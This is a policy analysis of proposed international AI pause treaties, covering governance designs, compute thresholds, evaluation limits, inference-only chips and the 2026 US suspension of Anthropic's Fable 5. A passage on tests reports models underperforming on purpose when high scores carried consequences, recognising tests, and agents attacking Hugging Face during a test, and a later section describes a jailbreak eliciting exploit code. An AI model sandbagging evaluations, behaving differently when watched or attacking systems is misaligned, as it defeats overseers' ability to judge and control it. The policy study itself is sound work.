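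A state could also use exemptions to protect a national champion. With the approval of two thirds of the council, the agency may allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. A state with enough allies on the council could get an exemption for a general-purpose model by presenting it as medical research.

The inspection rules are also weaker than the OPCW's. *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires a majority of the council to approve a challenge inspection, whereas OPCW inspections go ahead unless a large majority objects. The suspected state must grant access within 24 hours, but both it and the accuser must approve the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state reject inspectors in advance, but not after it has learned of an inspection. The draft AI treaty asks the agency to maintain lists of approved inspectors,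 and drafters could add that a state may not remove anyone from these lists once an inspection has been called.

Neither leading power, the United States or China, is likely to join a body that could outvote it. If one did join and then ignored an order, the agency would depend on the UN. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives a state five days to answer a question about its compliance, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and lets the council take serious cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. Both countries have a veto in the Security Council, so either could block action there after being outvoted in the agency.

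### A council of the United States and China

In MIRI's November 2025 report, Scher and colleagues replace the agency with a Coalition Technical Body and put it under an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps this arrangement. The technical body can order a pause on the same grounds as the agency in the online draft, but the council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto any of the technical body's decisions.

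Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where power over AI lies, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few countries have to consent. The two powers also don't have to rely on anyone else's judgement. Any training run in the monitored range would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, so either power could block a run in the other's territory by refusing to sign.

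Once a run has started, the vetoes favour the country that hosts it. If the technical body discovered that an American model had become skilled at breaking into computer networks and ordered a pause, the United States could veto the order. China could refuse to approve the next American run, but the draft leaves unclear whether its inspectors could withdraw an approval already given. Drafters could make each approval expire after a few weeks, so that the run continued only if both inspectors signed again. They could also bar a state from vetoing orders against projects on its own territory, as the OPCW bars the accused state from voting on an inspection.

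The two governments might also protect each other's leading companies by trading approvals for risky projects, and other countries that shared the danger could not stop them. The council may invite other parties to its discussions, but they would have no vote. The council's members would also pay the whole regular budget, so either power could weaken the technical body by withholding money. The report likens the council to the IAEA's board, which oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has many more members and no vetoes.

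### Certifying governments instead of models

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would deal with governments rather than companies. Each country's regulator would apply international standards to its own developers, and the organisation would certify countries that did this properly. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack explain in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a country could fail certification because its rules were too lax or because it did not enforce them.

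Company secrets would stay with domestic regulators, who could also respond quickly to a violation. Under the proposal, a state could be required to write the trade bans into its own law to gain a certificate. This addresses the usual reluctance of states to punish each other, because the bans would apply automatically and states would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

Certification is badly suited to an urgent pause. If a country's regulator let a dangerous training run continue, the organisation could only withdraw that country's certificate, and the developer might finish the model before the trade bans had any effect. Trade bans on the United States or China would also hurt the countries that imposed them. The proposal is partly modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with poor controls on money laundering. The task force suspended Russia's membership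 in February 2023. Ukraine had also asked it to blacklist Russia, but it did not, partly because its members decide by consensus.

The scheme covers only civilian AI and excludes systems that a state builds under its direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. A government could therefore shield a favoured company from a pause by moving its project into the defence ministry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that similar exemptions for defence and national security recur across the jurisdictions it covers, and that governments often do not publish the rules that apply instead.

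| Design | Who finds the danger | Who orders the pause | Who carries it out | Where a state can block it | How a state could shield its champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institutes | Institute in the developer's country | Unclear: the institute or its government | That government | In its own institute or ministry | Weaken the institute or narrow its tests |
| International agency (MIRI's online draft) | The agency | The agency, but the draft does not say which part | The government where the run takes place | In the agency's council, with enough votes, or in the Security Council, if it has a veto | Obtain an exemption or reject inspectors |
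| US–China council (MIRI's November 2025 report) | Technical body | Technical body, subject to either power's veto | The government where the run takes place | In the council, if it is one of the two powers | Veto the order or trade favours with the other power |
| Certification of states | National regulator | National regulator | The same country's authorities | In its own regulator | Move the project to the military |

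The November 2025 design is the most likely of the four to attract both the United States and China, because neither would have to accept being outvoted. For the same reason, it is poor at stopping either of them. It would be much stronger if approvals expired and the host had no veto, but both countries would then be harder to persuade.

### Conditional pause or standing halt

How much these bodies must decide depends on whether the treaty requires evidence of danger before a pause. Supporters of a conditional pause want to restrict only the models that cause concern. Scholefield and colleagues describe their treaty as a set of measures, most of which governments could adopt now, within a structure that can change as research improves. On this view, a government should not have to give up a useful technology before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous.

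Scher and colleagues reply that the evidence may arrive too late. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so they would halt development well before the point where it might become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training, which requires more intrusive measures. Waiting also lets more chips spread around the world and gives states time to build secret facilities. They accept that bans are usually a poor way to manage a dangerous technology, and that theirs would sacrifice real benefits, but they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction too great a risk to take for those benefits.

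A fixed limit also gives states less to argue about than a word such as "unacceptable", though they can still disagree about how to measure compliance. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit, while some seismologists thought the estimates of the Soviet explosions were too high because they ignored differences in the rock. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

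The choice between a conditional pause and a standing halt depends largely on how much warning tests would give. If dangerous abilities appear gradually and testers look often, a conditional pause could stop a project in time with much less disruption. If they appear suddenly, or between tests, only a standing halt would prevent the model from being built. The evidence so far is mixed. Testing has uncovered worrying behaviour before release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a test may reveal a danger only as the harm occurs. A treaty could also combine the two approaches, as MIRI's drafts do by banning the largest training runs and providing for case-by-case pauses of those in the monitored range.

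### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides whether development continues. It continues if the institute has to prove danger and stops if the developer has to prove safety. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about this. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests clear enough to persuade them and the public. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries must.

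Miotti and Wasil would ideally have developers prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but they acknowledge that nobody can currently do this. If a treaty imposed that standard strictly, no advanced model would pass, and the conditional pause would in effect become an indefinite halt. If testers instead had to prove that a model was dangerous, a developer could benefit from ignorance, because the less testers understood about the model, the harder it would be for them to prove the danger.

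Miotti's draft treaty sets a burden of proof that developers working between its two compute limits could meet. They must show that they follow safeguards such as information security, risk estimates and outside audits, which is easier than showing that a model is safe. The burden is much heavier for lifting the moratorium above the higher limit. An international agency may do so only on "compelling evidence" that it can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

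MIRI's report has the treaty's parties presume that any developer exceeding the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. No one has to prove what the developer intended, so a company caught running a huge secret project could not defend itself by claiming that it was building a translation tool.

A sensible rule for a conditional treaty would shift the burden of proof as evidence accumulates. Developers would have to show from the start that they had put the required safeguards in place. An institute that wanted a pause would need credible evidence of serious danger, and the developer would then have to answer it. If the answer left the testers unsure, the pause would continue.

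### What tests and safety cases can show

Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model can, for example, attack computer networks, deceive people, help someone acquire weapons or copy itself to other machines. The results can depend heavily on how testers word their requests, and no set of tests covers every way a model might cause harm. Righetti warns against reading too much into a pass, but thinks a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect. That holds only if the model performs as well as it can on the test.

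There is evidence that models sometimes underperform on tests when a high score would have consequences for them. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test along with a document stating that a high score would lead researchers to remove its arithmetic skills. The model scored worse than it did without that warning. A treaty that paused development of models that scored too high would create the same situation, and the treaty's text would be in the data used to train later models.

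Models can also recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell test transcripts from records of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI has already suspended its staff's access to one model after seeing conduct that its tests had missed. Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence, because breaking out of a test network, for example, shows that a model is capable of doing so.

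Righetti proposes working backwards from the evidence that would convince a sceptical official, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps untrained people make a biological weapon. In the summer of 2025, researchers ran a safer version in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus, some with AI models and others with only the internet. Few people in either group completed the core tasks, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This is useful evidence about the models of mid-2025, but a trial that takes months is too slow for deciding whether to interrupt a training run.

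Safety cases can draw on more than tests. The UK AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, have published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm in cyberattacks. That argument would hardly work for OpenAI's Astra, because the company was worried by the model's skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI would have to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, even if the model tries to get around them.

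Scholefield and colleagues would let institutes require safety cases to meet numerical risk limits, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for a chance of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate the failure rates of pumps and valves from long experience, but nobody has comparable records for loss of control over an advanced model, so any such figure would rest mostly on judgement. In 2026 a safety case cannot certify that a model is safe, though it can expose a weak argument.

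### Orders on incomplete evidence

Since conclusive evidence will be rare, a treaty needs a way to stop work briefly while testers investigate further. The International Court of Justice has a similar power. Before it decides a case, it can order provisional measures if the claimed rights are plausible and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm, as it did when it ordered a delay to Walter LaGrand's execution.

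Both MIRI drafts let the Director-General change compute limits and the boundaries of forbidden research at once when waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A majority is enough in the online draft, while in the report either power can refuse. This allows scientists to act first and governments to decide afterwards, but it applies to general rules. Pause orders against individual runs have no time limit in either text. A provisional power for a conditional treaty could read:

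> 1. A participating institute that has credible evidence that a model could cause catastrophic harm may order a pause in its development for up to 30 days. The state party with jurisdiction over the developer shall carry out the order within 24 hours.
> 2. During the pause the developer shall give testers the access they need and show why development can safely continue.
> 3. A panel of five institutes shall confirm or end the pause by majority vote. Institutes of the developer's state and of the state whose institute ordered the pause may not sit on the panel.
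> 4. If the panel does not decide within 30 days, the pause ends, unless the developer or its government has withheld evidence.
> 5. No institute may order a second provisional pause for the same model without new evidence.

Credible evidence might be a real attack, documents from a whistleblower, or a test result that a second team had reproduced. A high score on a single test would not be enough. The fourth paragraph removes the incentive to obstruct testing, because a government that kept testers out would only prolong the pause.

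A rival could still abuse the power by ordering a pause just before an important launch. The fifth paragraph limits such a pause to one month unless the rival finds something new. A month's delay would be expensive for a company, but Anthropic has already chosen to delay its next model by at least six weeks. Governments may find the panel harder to accept. If China's institute ordered a pause in an American project, neither country could vote, and institutes from countries such as Britain, Japan and Singapore would decide. Washington and Beijing would probably insist on choosing the possible panel members in advance, as the parties to an arbitration often do.

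## Setting what must stop, for how long, and how it restarts

A workable order has to list the activities it covers, set limits that engineers can measure, and specify when work may start again. An order just to stop "development" would be too vague to enforce.

### What the order covers

The order should first identify the model, along with copies saved during training and any new model the developer makes from them. If one company's model has a dangerous ability, its competitors' models may soon have it too, since they use similar methods. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 scheme for AI developers, would therefore have competitors pause related research too. Governments would have to define "related", perhaps as any project using the same training method at a similar scale.

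Pretraining, the first stage of training, is the easiest activity to stop because it occupies a large cluster of chips for months. Later training uses less computation but can still add a lot of ability. An order limited to pretraining would have allowed the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to be turned into the reasoning model R1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that this step took roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning, about a fifth of the computation spent on V3's pretraining.

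Companies could also split later training into many small runs, or have a large existing model write the training data for a new one, which looks like ordinary use of that model. The preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests a way to cover both, by adding together the computation used for initial training, later adjustment and generating synthetic data.

Delaying the public release of a finished model is not a pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a company that only delays release keeps building, so its models' abilities grow as fast as before.

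MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models because it aims to halt training before a dangerous one exists. A conditional order comes later, when the company may already be using the model internally, so it should also cover internal use. OpenAI briefly halted most internal use of its top models in September 2026. Restricting customers' access is also feasible. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have at least some documented procedures for limiting access, suspending customers or retiring models.

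Safety research is a harder problem because it also needs chips and models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists options for slowing American AI. One is to stop improving the leading models and use all the chips to serve customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares this with a version that gives the chips freed from development to safety research. The first version is easier to police because any research on the chips would be a violation. The second does more to make a later restart safe, but someone must confirm that the "safety research" is not improving the next model. One compromise would be to allow any study that doesn't change the model's parameters and to cap the computation for studies that do.

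### MIRI's limits and the alternatives

Scher and colleagues would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or further training an existing one with more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

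The ban would be strict enough to stop developers from training DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, again. Scher and colleagues put the first at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second at about 5 × 10²⁴. They acknowledge that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. They chose low limits because a limit set too high could be catastrophic, and they describe their figures as guesses that need more study.

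Other proposals set different limits. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has suggested a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and another of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model. The AI Futures Project's Plan A bases its limit on what AI can do instead of on compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes the plan as a deal between the United States and China in 2029, followed by a pause in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts. Existing laws in Europe, California and New York also use compute thresholds, but only to decide which developers have extra duties.

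| Proposal or law | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for later training | Ban |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Left to the AI safety institutes | Oversight, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| PauseAI | GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban until developers can build such systems safely and under democratic control |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Ban |
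| Plan A | The level of top human experts | Pause from 2035 to 2040 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | Extra duties |

A low limit gives up more of AI's benefits but leaves more time to react. The forum post *AI breakout time* compares this with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which restricted enrichment so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a state would need to reach the forbidden capability after it stops complying. If the limit is just below the dangerous level, one more training run might be enough. A low limit also makes cheating easier, because developers need fewer chips to exceed it.

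### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) at the 16-bit precision often used for training. In practice developers get perhaps half of that, because chips spend time waiting for data. Sixteen of them therefore deliver

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

Dividing each limit by this rate gives the first row of the table. The other rows show larger clusters under the same assumptions.

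| Cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 minutes | 34 minutes | 6 hours |

The owner of an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could pass the monitoring threshold undetected in about two weeks. Reaching the limit on later training would take five months, and reaching the level at which training is banned would take four years, by which time the chips would be badly out of date. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so using it would roughly halve these times.

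Someone evading the pause might connect many small clusters over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* therefore counts chips as one cluster if they sit in the same place, have fast connections between machines, or work together on a task. It also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI, the memory cap would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered chips and require five times as many separate clusters.

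A thousand H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks. At the 2025 price they would cost around $30 million, which many companies could afford. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of research on finding hidden chips, suggests that a pause is enforceable as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though the threshold may be higher if someone is actively hiding the chips. But 10,000 H100s could reach the limit in just over two days. The limit would therefore be hard to enforce just by looking for large data centres, and governments would also have to keep track of much smaller groups of chips.

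### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

A compute limit does not stop AI from becoming more capable. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even if the limit were below the compute developers commonly use.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's DeepSeek-R1 in about 15 months. After five years, it would match a run 243 times as large today, or 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To hold ability steady, the parties would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year. After a little more than four years, the ban would start at 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins in the draft. After five years of such gains, 16 chips could do in six days a job that now takes them four years.

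The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months (plausibly five to 14). In late 2025, Ho and other colleagues used benchmark scores and got a higher estimate, though they considered it broadly consistent with earlier work. In December 2025, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, suggested that the gain might be as large as 60-fold a year when developers are catching up with an ability that a leading model already has. He warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

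| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10²⁴ run is worth after one year | When it matches a 10²⁶ run of today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (low end, 2024 study) | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold (MIRI's assumption) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 5.3-fold (high end, 2024 study) | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 years |
| 60-fold (Scher's rough estimate) | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 years |

There is also evidence that a treaty would slow the erosion. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that most past efficiency gains came from a few innovations that help large models much more than small ones. If a treaty kept models small, their efficiency might therefore improve more slowly than the trend. Researchers would also have fewer chips for testing ideas. The threefold figure could be too high or too low, so the parties would do better to review the limit every year than to fix a schedule of cuts in advance.

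Two other changes weaken a fixed limit. Since OpenAI's o-series, models have been able to give better answers by computing for longer before they respond, and a limit on training does not count that computation. Aguirre's cap on running speed would limit it, though at a very high level. Chip factories would also keep working during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* explains that the stock of computing power therefore grows even if everyone complies, so a state that later cheated could take less time to match the most capable models built before the pause.

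### Whether to restrict research

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as computation. Steady gains in efficiency would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous. The researchers doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. Another jump could come with little warning. Methods other than deep learning might also need far fewer chips, so a compute limit would hardly restrain them.

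The draft treaty would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would help people evade verification. Work on narrow applications could continue. The treaty would permit medium-sized training runs, but developers could use only approved methods in them, such as those on an official list.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The boundary between safety research and other research is hard to draw, so a broad ban would also stop some of the safety research that the pause is meant to provide time for. Ideas are also hard to keep secret. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order stopping the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information. AI research would be even harder to contain,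 since many of its methods are already public. But new discoveries may depend on a limited group, as Scher and colleagues estimate that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, prefer incentives to a ban. Governments would decide in advance when AI that automates AI research becomes severely dangerous. If a company crossed that threshold, governments would encourage it to move resources from its riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether even this slowdown would do more good than harm. Their approach would not affect most scientists, but it would only slow algorithmic progress.

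A pause of a few weeks on one model can probably do without a general research ban, since research would make little progress in that time. A limit meant to last many years would need either restrictions on research or repeated lowering, which would eventually bring computers that ordinary people own under the limit.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on building a pause into AI chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models, for example to answer a question. The pause might last ten years and include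 both the United States and China.

To train a model, a developer runs data forward through the network, measures the error, and works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. Inference, or running the trained model, needs only the forward step. A manufacturer could therefore make chips that lack operations needed for training, or chips that run only approved models. In the strictest version, it would build a model's parameters into the circuits. Such chips already exist but are not very attractive economically, because new models soon replace old ones. In an opinion article in Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue that a pause would make these chips more attractive.

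The plan depends on a few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys their mirrors from a single German firm. *The Closing Window* (2026) agrees that new production is much easier to track than chips already sold. That advantage would disappear if production spread to many more factories, or if someone found a way to make AI chips without huge plants, which the paper calls speculative.

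*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. Some existing chips sold for inference can easily be adapted for training, so designers would have to make future ones much worse at it. Companies could also use inference-only chips for much of the work in reinforcement learning, because a model makes many attempts at a task before the developer adjusts its parameters, and those attempts are inference. A company could then make the adjustments on a few hidden training chips.

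Governments would also have to control existing training chips until they could phase them out. Fithian says that businesses leave long paper trails, such as tax records, when they buy such expensive equipment. But the article in Mint concedes that the pause might not last without a complete enough count of these chips.

Fithian considers large-scale cheating very difficult. He told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s and ran at half speed, the total would be between 5 and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, hundreds of times MIRI's limit. His argument is therefore much stronger for a treaty that covers only models beyond Astra than for one that also tries to stop smaller models. Limiting the plan to models beyond Astra would make it easier to enforce, but models that MIRI would not let anyone train again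 would stay in use.

Eichengreen and colleagues say the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the threefold trend continued for ten years, a training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need only two. That is a rough extrapolation, but even much slower progress would make cheating easier. With no new competitors, the companies that own the approved models could also become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could still use training chips for declared and transparent work.

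### When the limits end

Proposed pauses range from five years, as in Plan A, to decades. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want a treaty that could last for decades. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also expects that making the risk very small would take many years, because he doubts researchers are just a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe.

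A pause on a single model can end when the developer fixes the problem and the testers confirm the fix. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes letting developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. A test for ending a standing limit on all large models is harder to write, because nobody can list in advance every problem researchers will have to solve.

Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that raises or removes a limit, and he imagines a series of gradual increases. He proposes four criteria for judging such conditions. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the condition should reflect the real level of risk even when companies try to meet it artificially or opponents of AI try to keep the limit in place. The second is sovereignty, since states will hesitate to join if they cannot act on their own changing view of the danger. The condition should also be easy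 to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. Accuracy and verifiability often conflict, because measuring progress in safety is harder than counting chips.

A treaty could set no conditions for relaxing its restrictions, which would suit people who think nobody should ever build certain kinds of AI. The parties could still end it by unanimous consent. Finke gives this option a medium score for accuracy and low scores for sovereignty and precedent. He surveyed eight arms-control and environmental treaties or pairs of treaties and found no specific criteria for ending the whole agreement in any of them.

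A fixed end date is the easiest condition to verify. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. But reaching the date would not show whether AI has become safer. Developers who expected the limit to expire could spend the time preparing to race, and businesses would know when to lobby for its end.

A council of experts could judge the danger directly, for example by estimating the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limit. Finke expects governments to disagree with the council, because they may care more about, say, unemployment or be willing to accept more risk. They would then see its decision as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

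The council could instead decide whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. One candidate is to extract the algorithms inside a neural network and prove that they meet safety requirements, as Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed. Experts can check a proof, but a list written today might leave out the most important danger.

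Scher and colleagues suggest conditions of this broader kind, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. However, they expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in more advanced models, which the treaty would forbid. The parties might therefore be unable to collect some of the evidence for lifting the limit until they had begun to lift it.

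Finke recommends a pause for a fixed period, followed by conditions that a new organisation would write. The parties would set up the organisation at the start, so it would have the whole period to study when development could safely continue. He would also let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The parties would get a guaranteed minimum pause without first settling today's scientific disputes. But they would be agreeing to conditions not yet written, and states that disliked those conditions could refuse to accept them.

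The 1991 protocol that bans mining in Antarctica is a partial precedent. From 2048, any of the states that govern the continent under the Antarctic Treaty can call a conference to review the protocol. Even then, the ban would remain until binding rules on mining were in force.

The ban on commercial whaling shows the risk of relying on experts to settle the restart. The International Whaling Commission voted for the ban in 1982 and promised a review by 1990. Its scientists developed a method for setting safe catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994, but the members have never agreed to lift the ban. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

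An AI treaty would need to specify whether its limit on model development expires or continues if the new organisation reaches no agreement. If the limit expired, the state most eager to build could end it by blocking a decision, and if it continued, the most cautious state could prolong it in the same way. Continuing is the safer default when a mistake could be irreversible, though it makes states more likely to withdraw from the treaty.

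The parties should also raise the limit gradually. After five years of threefold annual gains, raising it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP in one step would be like allowing a run of 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP today, at least 30 times the rough estimate for Astra. Even a tenfold increase would be a large jump, so testers would need time to examine the resulting models before the next increase.

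## Giving national authorities the power to stop a project

A government that had accepted all these limits might still have no legal way to switch off AI chips, because officials in a democracy generally cannot enter a company's premises or halt its work unless a law allows it. At the end of 2026, none of the United States, the European Union, China or Britain had a law written for stopping a training run, although most of them had some way to keep a finished model from users.

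### What the law has to provide

A regulator has to know that someone is planning a large training run. Companies can register their runs, but a company with something to hide won't, so the law also needs to require data centre owners and cloud companies to report customers who use enough computing power to train a forbidden model.

The regulator then needs the power to block a project. Under a licensing law, a developer needs permission to start a large run, so an unlicensed run is illegal from the beginning. If officials can only order a run to stop, they must discover the danger and act before the run finishes. Even under a standing halt, officials need authority to shut down a run that violates it.

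The developer may ignore an order or be based abroad, so the law also has to bind the cloud company and the owner of the chips, who can cut off the machines. If the fine is smaller than the expected profit from finishing the model, a company may pay it and continue, which is a reason to make executives personally liable.

Employees are the people most likely to know about a secret project. The West learned this when a director at Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons program, defected. Employees who report a forbidden training run need protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements. Courts need the power to review stop orders so that authorities do not abuse them. Military and intelligence projects need an inspector with security clearance who reports to the head of government, because ordinary regulators usually cannot enter them. Without such an inspector,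 a leader may not know that an order was ignored, as when the CIA kept toxins that Nixon had ordered destroyed.

### How the United States stopped Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government forced a leading model offline. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to only a few partners who defend computer networks. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, or a way past the safeguards, and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

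David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also reports the company's account, which was that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor flaws.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic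 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

Two weeks later, the department allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and had promised the government early access to powerful new models for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026).

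It remains unclear how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks spoke of a working cyberweapon, while Anthropic says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, but the government has not published evidence that would show which account is right.

The episode shows that a government can take a model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, at least when a law-abiding company runs the model on its own servers. Wilful violations of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, which gives a company good reason to comply before contesting an order. However, the order restricted access to only two named models, so Anthropic's American staff could apparently have gone on training a successor.

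### Whether export law can carry that weight

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, which takes effect without public consultation. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chip technology to specific Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The regulation the department cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order covered all foreign citizens except lawful US residents.

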